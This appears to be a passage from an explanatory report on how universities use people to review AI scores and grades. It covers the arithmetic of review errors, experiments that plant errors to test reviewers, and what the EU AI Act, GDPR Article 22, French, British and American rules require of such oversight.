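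The strongest evidence in favour of combining people and algorithms is a randomized trial in another American county. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave teams of about five social workers access to a risk score for a random selection of reported families (N = 4,681). The teams made the same number of investigations with and without the score, but children in families whose scores were available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that they spent less effort looking up a family's history and more on what had recently changed. Most of the benefit came in complicated cases.

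Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This estimate is less certain because, for legal and practical reasons, the trial had no group of families for whom the algorithm alone decided. The trial did not measure how often workers caught a wrong score. Its results are most relevant to work such as student advising, where advisers learn things that are missing from the record.

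### When review adds more errors than it removes

A reviewer can catch most of a tool's errors and still make the result worse. If a tool processes 10,000 files and gets 300 wrong, a reviewer who corrects 60% of the errors fixes 180 and leaves 120. But if the reviewer also wrongly overrides 5% of the 9,700 files the tool got right, that adds 485 errors, for a total of 605, about twice as many as the tool made alone.

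Let e be the share of files the tool gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of sound files that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Review reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > w × (1 − e)

If the machine gets 3% of decisions wrong (e) and reviewers correct 60% of those errors (c), review leaves the total number of errors unchanged when reviewers wrongly change 1.86% of the correct decisions (w). If they wrongly change 5%, review increases the total even if they correct every machine error, since in 10,000 decisions they would remove 300 errors and introduce 485.

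| Tool errors | Errors corrected | Sound files wrongly overridden | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60% (180) | 5% (485) | 605 |
| 300 | 90% (270) | 5% (485) | 515 |
| 300 | 60% (180) | 1.86% (180) | 300 |
| 300 | 60% (180) | 1% (97) | 217 |
| 1,000 | 60% (600) | 5% (450) | 850 |

The last row shows that the same reviewer is useful when the tool is worse. With c = 60% and w = 5%, review reduces the total number of errors once the tool gets more than 7.7% of files wrong. As a tool improves, its reviewers have to become more careful about overriding it. At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who corrects 60% of the errors can wrongly change only 0.6% of the correct files without adding more errors than they remove.

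A university can improve this result with the same reviewers. Suppose it can identify 1,000 files that contain 200 of the 300 errors, and sends only these to the reviewer. The reviewer corrects 120 errors and introduces 40, so 220 remain instead of 605. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, makes the related point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. The weakness is that nobody reads the other 9,000 files, which still contain 100 errors.

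Another option is to let an override take effect only if a second person independently agrees. If both people have the same rates as before and their mistakes are unrelated, together they would correct 36% of the errors and introduce errors into 0.25% of the correct files, leaving about 216 errors. The second person would need to read only the 665 files that the first wanted to change.

The calculation counts every error equally, but some errors may do more harm than others. If a mistaken rejection by the tool does more than 2.7 times (485/180) as much harm as a mistaken override, even the reviewer who leaves 605 errors prevents more harm than they cause.

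### Planted errors and cited evidence

Few experiments measure both rates that this calculation needs. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) came close to measuring both, using an AI system that rates teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, first rated 12 videos on ten qualities without help, using a scale from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's ratings and reasons, recorded how far they agreed, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had secretly replaced some of the AI's ratings with ones at least two points higher or lower. After discarding doubtful cases, they had 26 planted errors left.

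The experts expressed low agreement with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the correct ratings. If they had overridden every such rating, review would have reduced errors only if the AI got more than 18.5% of its ratings wrong. Of the 86 ratings that the researchers did not alter, six (7%) were more than one point from the reference rating. At that error rate, the experts' overrides would have added about three errors for each one they removed.

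The experts decided whether to change their own ratings, not whether to override the AI's. They changed their ratings for 21% of the planted errors and 17% of the correct ratings. An expert whose rating was already sound had no reason to change it, so a low figure for planted errors is not a failure. Seeing the AI's ratings brought the experts closer to the reference ratings, reducing the average gap from 0.87 points to 0.73. That gain may be too high, because the researcher who set the reference ratings had also read the AI's comments.

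Reviewers check documents better when a tool shows them where to look. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an experiment on court cases that a creditor can win because the debtor never responded. Reviewers checked whether the creditor's documents met certain requirements, such as stating the date of the last payment. An assistant that cited the relevant passages raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and cut their review time by 24% to 34%.

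Each answer was in the documents, and the citation showed the reviewer where. The task resembles checking a transcript for a required course, not judging an essay. The gain also combines the assistant's help with people's ability to catch its mistakes, so it does not measure that ability separately.

### Graders who could not stop grading

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied how people approach overseeing AI in a university. In four workshops, they gave 12 experienced graders in computer science and psychology 41 answers to each of two exercises, which an OpenAI model had marked, along with a sample solution. They told the graders that the university's examination rules required a person to check whether the marks were valid, and gave them 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer.

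Most workshop participants began regrading every answer and comparing their mark with the AI's. Participants in all four groups found this inefficient. One complained that graders still had to read and assess everything, and then compare the marks as well. The workshops did not measure how many wrong marks the graders found.

After discussing the task, the graders preferred to check only some of the answers. Some would have checked answers with no points or full points, where they expected the AI to do worst, and others would have checked students who had narrowly failed. A reviewer who checks only full marks can only take points away, and one grader who tried this felt bad about it. Checking only narrow fails can help a student who was wrongly failed, but it misses students who passed by mistake. Some graders suggested starting with the answers they would most enjoy checking, which would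 not protect the other students.

The groups then designed their own screens for the task. Two left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer because it encouraged people to regrade. Several participants wanted to see how confident the AI was in each mark so they could start with the marks with the lowest confidence, although this would miss mistakes it made with high confidence.

### Three layers of oversight

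A consistent bias is hard to see in any single case, so someone also has to compare many cases. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) compared human marks on handwritten university exams with those given by Anthropic's coding agent. The totals had a correlation of 0.97, but the AI gave 0.68 marks more on average, even though it had detailed marking instructions. The extra marks matter most for students close to a grade boundary.

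If the difference between the AI's mark and a human's typically varied by two marks from one exam to the next, the university could estimate the average difference to within about 0.4 marks by having both mark the same 100 exams. It could then correct every student's total at once.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build the distinction between single cases and wider patterns into a framework for human oversight, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields. They argue that effective oversight often needs at least three layers:

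| Layer | What people monitor | What they can do | University example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Single outputs, before they cause harm | Correct or stop one output | An officer corrects a misread grade |
| Systemic | Patterns over many cases | Retrain or redesign the tool, or change how staff use it | An analyst finds that marks are too high and adjusts them |
| Compliance | Whether the system meets legal and contractual duties | Enforce those duties | A compliance officer makes a vendor fix its software |

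One person can work in more than one layer, but a warning from one layer is useful only if someone in another layer acts on it, as the failed exam at Mexico's national university showed.

The framework is a way to plan and document oversight, and Gaube and colleagues have not shown that it reduces errors. They tried their documentation template on four examples, including hiring. By filling it in for the hiring example, they found that two people were formally responsible for oversight, so each might have left the work to the other.

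### How a university could test its reviewers

The experiments suggest several conditions under which review is likely to be worth having, and a university can test each of them.

Reviewers need information that does not come from the tool, which the Allegheny workers had and the monitors in Switzerland lacked. A university could test whether reviewers use such information by introducing a mistake into the tool's copy of some practice files, leaving the originals intact, and seeing whether reviewers' decisions follow the originals. It also helps if reviewers form a view before they see the tool's output. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes a system in Catalonia that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Staff see its assessment before they confirm or modify it, and they agree with it 96.8% of the time. This could mean that the tool is usually right or that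 staff rarely question it. A university can tell which is the case if its reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the tool's.

Experiments can also measure how much time reviewers need. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer caught none of the planted errors in financial drafts when it could not look anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A university could run a similar test on people by giving groups of reviewers two, five or ten minutes per file and comparing the share of errors each group catches. The results would help it estimate how many errors a given quota would let through.

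Authority is harder to test, because reviewers may have a formal right to override the tool but find it hard to use in practice. A university can measure how much longer it takes to disagree with the tool than to accept its output, and how often a superior reverses an override. At Texas, disagreeing with GRADE meant writing a full review. The Allegheny workers overrode many "mandatory" labels even though they needed approval, so an extra step does not always stop people. Reviewers who see the same mistake repeatedly also need to be able to report it to someone who can change or suspend the tool.

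Without feedback, reviewers cannot learn which of their overrides were mistakes, and admissions officers get no feedback on the applicants they reject. Practice files with known answers can provide some of what is missing. If feedback works, reviewers should correct more of the machine's errors and override fewer of its correct decisions after several rounds of practice.

The most direct test is to plant errors in reviewers' normal work and, before any decision takes effect, remove the ones they miss. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 46% and 74%. If they catch 120 of 200, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%.

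The university must also measure wrong overrides. These should be rare, so measuring them takes more files. If reviewers wrongly override 4 of 400 files without errors, the true rate could be as high as 2.5%. That is above the break-even point of 1.86% in the example with 300 errors, so review might still be doing more harm than good. If they wrongly override 10 of 1,000, the true rate is probably no higher than 1.8%.

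Errors planted to test reviewers have to resemble the tool's real ones. Reviewers who notice a grade changed from 17 to 11 may still miss a summary that leaves out a student's illness. The planted errors must also be rare, because people who find a mistake in one file out of four will look harder than people who find one in 30.

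## What the law requires of universities and their reviewers

What most laws on automated decisions require depends on whether a person took part, and few set a standard for how many of a tool's errors that person must catch. Two European laws matter most for universities. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also covers many tools that only advise people, but its main rules for universities don't apply until December 2, 2027. British and American rules are looser, and the most detailed American one doesn't cover most universities.

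### Which university tools the AI Act covers

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists four such uses in education:

- determining access or admission, or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes
- assessing what level of education a person will receive or be able to access
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

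The first use covers scoring application essays, the second covers AI grading, and the fourth covers the kind of surveillance that Mexico's national university tried. A dropout risk score like Georgia State's is harder to place, because it predicts whether students will finish their degrees and doesn't assess what they have learned. The list is exhaustive (European Commission, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026), so a tool that fits no entry is not high-risk, however much it influences staff. The education entries don't mention research grants. A search of syllabi like the one in Texas could fall under a separate entry on employment if a university used it to monitor or evaluate its professors.

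A university can't avoid the high-risk category by having a person approve each result. Under the draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system's purpose is on the high-risk list. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply once a system is classified as high-risk.

The Commission has not yet finalized the guidelines, which the Act required it to publish by February 2, 2026. It released the draft on May 19 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). Even the final version will not bind the courts. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow it, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can interpret the Act authoritatively.

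### The exemption for preparatory work

Article 6 of the Act exempts some systems whose purpose is on the list from high-risk status. The system must pose no significant risk of harm, and it must do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them, or prepare for an assessment. Such a system is always high-risk if it profiles people. The GDPR defines profiling as any automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their interests, reliability or behaviour.

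A tool's classification therefore depends largely on whether it evaluates applicants or only processes their files. *Education and vocational training*, the European Commission's page of examples, lists as exempt any software that translates documents, finds duplicates or extracts data from transcripts. It classifies software as high-risk if it evaluates applications and transcripts to determine eligibility, or uses income and family size to determine who qualifies for a scholarship. The Commission interprets profiling broadly. It includes a system that assigns children to schools by address, siblings and available places, even though the system does not judge a child's ability.

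Summaries fall between these examples. A tool that copies an applicant's courses into a table is probably exempt. The argument for an exemption is much weaker if the tool also picks out what an officer should consider, as the summaries that Stony Brook is testing do, because it is then selecting the evidence for the decision. The draft guidelines also treat a summariser and the scoring tool it feeds as one system if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals, so a vendor cannot avoid the rules by dividing a product into harmless parts.

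One of the Commission's examples is difficult to reconcile with the profiling rule. A human supervisor in an online exam suspects a student of cheating and asks an AI system to check. The system compares the student's typing and mouse movements with known patterns of cheating and reports that the behaviour is consistent with them. The Commission treats the system as exempt because it improves work that a person had already completed. But the system uses personal data to evaluate a student's behaviour, which looks like profiling. The exemption would also apply when the system's report may have the most influence, since a supervisor who already suspects a student will probably find a confirming report persuasive.

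The vendor makes the initial decision on whether its product is exempt. It must document its reasons and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. If the assessment is wrong, a university that relies on it may not find out until an authority or an applicant challenges it.

### What the Act requires of oversight

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A university that builds its own tool has the responsibilities of both.

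Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, override or reverse a result, and stop the system. It does not require a person to approve each output. The one exception is identifying people remotely by their biometric data, where two people must generally confirm a result before anyone acts on it.

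Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article does not mention time, though "support" could reasonably include it. An officer who can override a score but has only 15 seconds for each file has authority without much support. Deployers must also monitor the system, tell affected people that they are subject to it, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

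*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A vendor can display a warning about over-reliance, but the university sets the daily quota of files and decides whether staff see the score before they read the application. A duty to make people aware of the bias is also hard to enforce. An authority can check that the warning exists, but a reviewer who has read it may still accept a wrong score.

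Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That is long enough for most appeals but far too short for checking whether a score predicted how students later did. If a university scores applicants in January 2028 and they graduate in 2031, it will need records more than three years old to compare the scores with the results. Georgia State's missing risk scores show that a university can't make this comparison if nobody can retrieve the records. But data protection law allows organisations to keep identifiable data only as long as they need it, so a university would have to plan such an evaluation in advance.

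Finally, Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The university must explain what role the AI had and the main elements of the decision, even if a person made the final decision. The right does not entitle the applicant to a new decision. It also doesn't cover systems that are exempt from the high-risk category, so a student whose AI summary left out an illness might have no right under this article to learn that the summary existed.

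### What applies before December 2027

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties for university tools from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The EU delayed them because technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. The right in Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, but it depends on a system being high-risk. The rules that define that category are postponed, so the right probably has no practical effect until they apply.

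The Act will cover a system already on the market before December 2, 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design does not change. The exception for older systems applies to a product's type and model, not to each copy, so if a private university bought an unchanged essay scorer in 2029, neither the university nor the vendor would have the high-risk duties. Vendors often update language models, which may limit the exception, but it is unclear whether replacing the underlying model would always count as a significant change.

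Parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that infer people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. An AI interviewer can ask an applicant about a research project, but it can't rate how anxious or enthusiastic the applicant seems. Universities must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The 2026 regulation softened this duty, so universities no longer have to ensure any particular level of knowledge.

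The same regulation now allows a university to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct certain harmful biases. The university must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It may not pass the sensitive data to anyone else, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias, or sooner if their retention period ends. European universities therefore have a clearer legal basis for looking for discrimination like that at St George's, but this provision does not require them to do so.

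### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to universities. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing someone a place would normally count as such an effect. The GDPR prohibits these decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. If the university relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

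For years, an organisation could argue that Article 22 did not apply if a person signed the decision. The CJEU weakened that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender negative information about a woman identified as OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had used them. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

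The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU reasoned that people would lose their protection if the score were treated as only a preparatory step. Only the lender would then count as having made a decision, and it generally could not explain the score, although SCHUFA could. Applicants face the same problem when a university buys scores from a vendor.

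The ruling depended on a finding of fact about how lenders behaved, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, points out. It is hard to establish whether university staff rely on scores in the same way. The university in the American field experiment rejected about 96% of the applicants on whom its two models disagreed, so nearly everyone with a low score would have been rejected even if officers had never looked at the scores. A high rejection rate among low scorers is therefore weak evidence that staff relied on the scores. Universities could get better evidence by randomly varying the scores officers see, as that experiment did, or by asking officers to record a judgement before they see the score.

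It is also unsettled how far the ruling applies when a single university both produces the score and makes the decision. The court stressed that the case involved three parties. One of its concerns was that nobody could both explain the score and answer for the decision, which is less of a problem when there are only two parties. But even without the SCHUFA argument, a court could find that a decision rested solely on automated processing if the officer approves every recommendation without opening a file, because that officer adds little to the software's decision.

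Automated decisions may not use data about health, religion or ethnic origin unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Applicants often write about these subjects in personal essays, so a university that let software reject people based on their essays would have trouble keeping such information out of the decision.

The European Commission had proposed changes to Article 22 in a separate package of amendments. In *The Digital Omnibus*, the campaign group EDRi said the changes would weaken one of the GDPR's key safeguards and reported that a draft compromise between member states had dropped them.

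### What an explanation must contain

People subject to an automated decision can also demand meaningful information about the logic behind it. The CJEU explained what this means in a 2025 case about an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the organisation responsible must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It could be appropriate to tell the person how different data would have changed the result.

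This is easy for a formula based on grades. A university could write, "Your total was 68 and the cut-off was 71. With 15 instead of 12 in mathematics, you would have received an offer." Publishing a list of weights would make a simple model easier to audit, but would not by itself satisfy the court if an ordinary applicant could not work out what the weights meant for them.

Essay scores are harder to explain. A university can tell an applicant that a 9 instead of a 6 for the essay would have led to an offer, but this doesn't explain why the essay got a 6. A language model can write a plausible reason, but that reason may not describe how it arrived at the score, and the court requires an account of what the organisation actually did. The university could at least test whether the stated reason made a difference by changing one feature of the essay at a time, such as its length or grammar,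 and rescoring it.

If a vendor claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, the organisation must give the disputed information to a court or the data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides. A university that cannot get this information from its vendor may be unable to meet its own duty, so it needs to secure access in the contract.

### Parcoursup and its local formulas

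For years, France has required selection criteria to be published. Since 2018, most applicants to the first year of higher education have used a national platform called Parcoursup. Each program has a committee that ranks its applicants, and the platform sends offers based on these rankings. The education ministry gives committees a decision-support tool in which they choose items from each applicant's file, mostly grades, and assign a weight to each. The tool calculates a total for every applicant and produces a provisional ranking, which the committee can change.

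A tool that ranks applicants using preset weights may fall outside the AI Act, because the Act does not cover systems that only follow rules set entirely by people. The GDPR does not exclude such systems. A committee with 5,000 files and 100 places can't reconsider every position in the ranking, so the weights probably determine the result for most applicants.

The French government published the code of Parcoursup, the national admissions platform, in 2018 but let universities keep their local criteria secret. The law that created Parcoursup allowed rejected applicants to ask how a program had examined their own application. Its stated reason for not requiring more disclosure was the confidentiality of the committees' deliberations. The students' union UNEF asked the University of the Antilles for its local procedures, and an administrative court in Guadeloupe ordered the university to release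 them in February 2019. Four months later, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, overturned the order because only applicants had a right to the information.

UNEF then challenged the law itself. In decision 2020-834 QPC of April 3, 2020, the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether French laws are constitutional, upheld it with a condition. The Council accepted that committees needed some confidentiality, but held that denying everyone else access even after the process had ended would be excessive. Once the admission round is over, each institution must therefore publish the criteria it used and state, where relevant, how far it used algorithms. The Council also noted that a decision on an application can't rest solely on an algorithm, because the committee and then the head of the institution must assess the application's merits.

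The duty has made more information public, but usually not enough to reconstruct a ranking. Programs publish reports in a standard format that labels each criterion "essential", "very important", "important" or "complementary". Suppose a program calls mathematics essential, and two applicants have these grades out of 20:

| Applicant | Mathematics | French | Total if mathematics counts for 60% | Total if mathematics counts for 40% |
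|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chloé | 16 | 10 | 13.6 | 12.4 |
| Hugo | 12 | 15 | 13.2 | 13.8 |

Chloé ranks higher with the first weighting and Hugo with the second, and the label "essential" fits both weightings. Since 2023, program pages have also shown percentage weights for broad groups of criteria, such as academic results. This helps applicants choose where to apply, but a single group can include many subjects. In February 2020, France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, had recommended publishing the committees' algorithms.

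The reports also can't show how often a committee changed the provisional ranking. A program could publish that figure without revealing its deliberations on individuals. If the committee moved only 12 of 5,000 applicants, readers would have good reason to ask how carefully it had assessed the others.

### Definitions of human involvement in Britain and California

The GDPR does not define how much a person must do before a decision is no longer "solely" automated, but two newer sets of rules try to. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that took effect in February 2026. California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses already using it have until January 1, 2027 to comply.

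| Law | When software counts as making the decision | Universities covered |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | The decision rests solely on automated processing, which can include a score that someone else draws on strongly | Public and private |
| UK: 2025 Act | No person has meaningful involvement in the decision | Public and private |
| California: privacy rules | No person meets all three conditions: knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision | For-profit companies above a certain size |

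The British definition leaves "meaningful" open, but whoever applies it must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. California's definition is more useful to a university designing a review process, because the university can check each condition. For example, the coordinator of Purdue's summer research program could interpret the model's scores and had the authority to ignore them, but spent an average of 12 seconds on each applicant and so probably couldn't analyse much other information. The California rules don't apply to Purdue, which is a public university in Indiana. They don't apply to the University of California or Stanford either, because they cover businesses and not public or nonprofit institutions.

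Meeting all three conditions would not prove that review works, because a reviewer who meets them can still miss most of the tool's mistakes.

Britain's new law is also more permissive than the GDPR about what software may decide. An organisation can generally automate a decision that doesn't use sensitive data, provided it tells the person about the decision and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These rules were in force when the British research network CRANE let AI reject half of its grant proposals. If losing the chance of a £50,000 grant affects a researcher significantly, which is arguable, CRANE could lawfully have used AI this way but owed the applicants those safeguards. Its general warning that it might use AI would not have met the duty to tell them about the decision itself.

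### Other American rules

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act let two Chapel Hill students see their essay scores, but it does not give that right to applicants who never enrol.

Civil rights law applies whether a person or software discriminates. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any program that receives federal money, which includes almost every university. Title IX does the same for sex, but exempts undergraduate admissions at private colleges. A deduction for foreign names like the one at St George's would be strong evidence of intentional discrimination. A model that marks down plain writing, and so disadvantages one group without anyone intending it, is much harder to challenge. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals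 can't sue under Title VI over unequal effects alone. Federal agencies could still act on such effects, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give such enforcement low priority.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. As passed, it covered AI that was a substantial factor in decisions about educational enrolment or opportunities. Applicants would receive notice, and rejected applicants could learn the reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed the law's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, while its terms were still in dispute.

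Professional ethics guidance covers some of what the law doesn't. In 2025, the National Association for College Admission Counseling (NACAC) added a section on AI to its ethics guide, urging colleges to use AI in ways consistent with transparency, integrity, fairness and respect for students' dignity. Colleges can do much of this without new legislation. But the guide is voluntary, because NACAC stopped enforcing its code after the Justice Department brought an antitrust case against it in 2019. A rejected applicant can cite the guide in a complaint but can't use it to make a college explain its decision.

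### A second reader and an automatic offer

Two invented European universities show how the rules work together. The first uses a model as the second reader to score essays, much as Virginia Tech does, and staff make all admission decisions.

The first university's model probably does not qualify for the AI Act's exemption for systems that improve completed human work. The university might argue that it does, because the model only checks a score a person has already given. But the model evaluates applicants' writing to help choose among them, which looks like profiling, and its score can trigger another reading before the decision. From December 2027 the university would therefore have to train its overseers, monitor the system, keep logs and tell applicants about it, unless the rules for older systems gave it longer.

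Article 22 of the GDPR is less of an obstacle, because a person reads every essay and decides every case. Suppose the essay counts for 10 points out of 100 and the model supplies half of those. The model's score can then change an applicant's total by at most five points, which doesn't change the outcome for most applicants. But if the cut-off is 70 and an applicant has 66 points before the model's score is added, that score decides the outcome unless an officer looks beyond the total. The CJEU has not said whether a score that is decisive only for people near a cut-off plays the "determining role" it described in the SCHUFA case. The university could reduce the risk by having an officer reconsider every applicant within five points of the cut-off without seeing the model's score.

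The second university wants software that makes offers to applicants who clearly meet the requirements and refers everyone else to staff, as Edith Cowan has proposed. The system is high-risk under the AI Act because it evaluates applicants and determines admission. Article 14 would still allow automatic offers, as long as people could monitor the system, stop it and reverse its results.

The GDPR is harder to satisfy. An offer has legal effects, and Article 22 covers favourable decisions too, so the university needs one of the three exceptions. It could argue that automation is necessary for its contract with the student, but this is difficult if staff have always handled the same applications. Consent is doubtful if applicants fear that refusing will hurt their chances. A national law that authorises automatic offers and provides safeguards would be the firmest basis.

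The referrals also need attention, even though staff decide each one. Suppose 10,000 people apply and the university can make 3,000 offers. If the software makes 2,800 of them, staff have 200 left for the 7,200 applicants it referred and must reject 97% of those applicants. Although a person would sign each rejection, an applicant could reasonably argue, as OQ did about her credit score, that the real decision came earlier, when the software made nearly all the offers. If the university instead limited automatic offers to 1,500, staff could make offers to 1,500 of the other 8,500 applicants, or about 18%.
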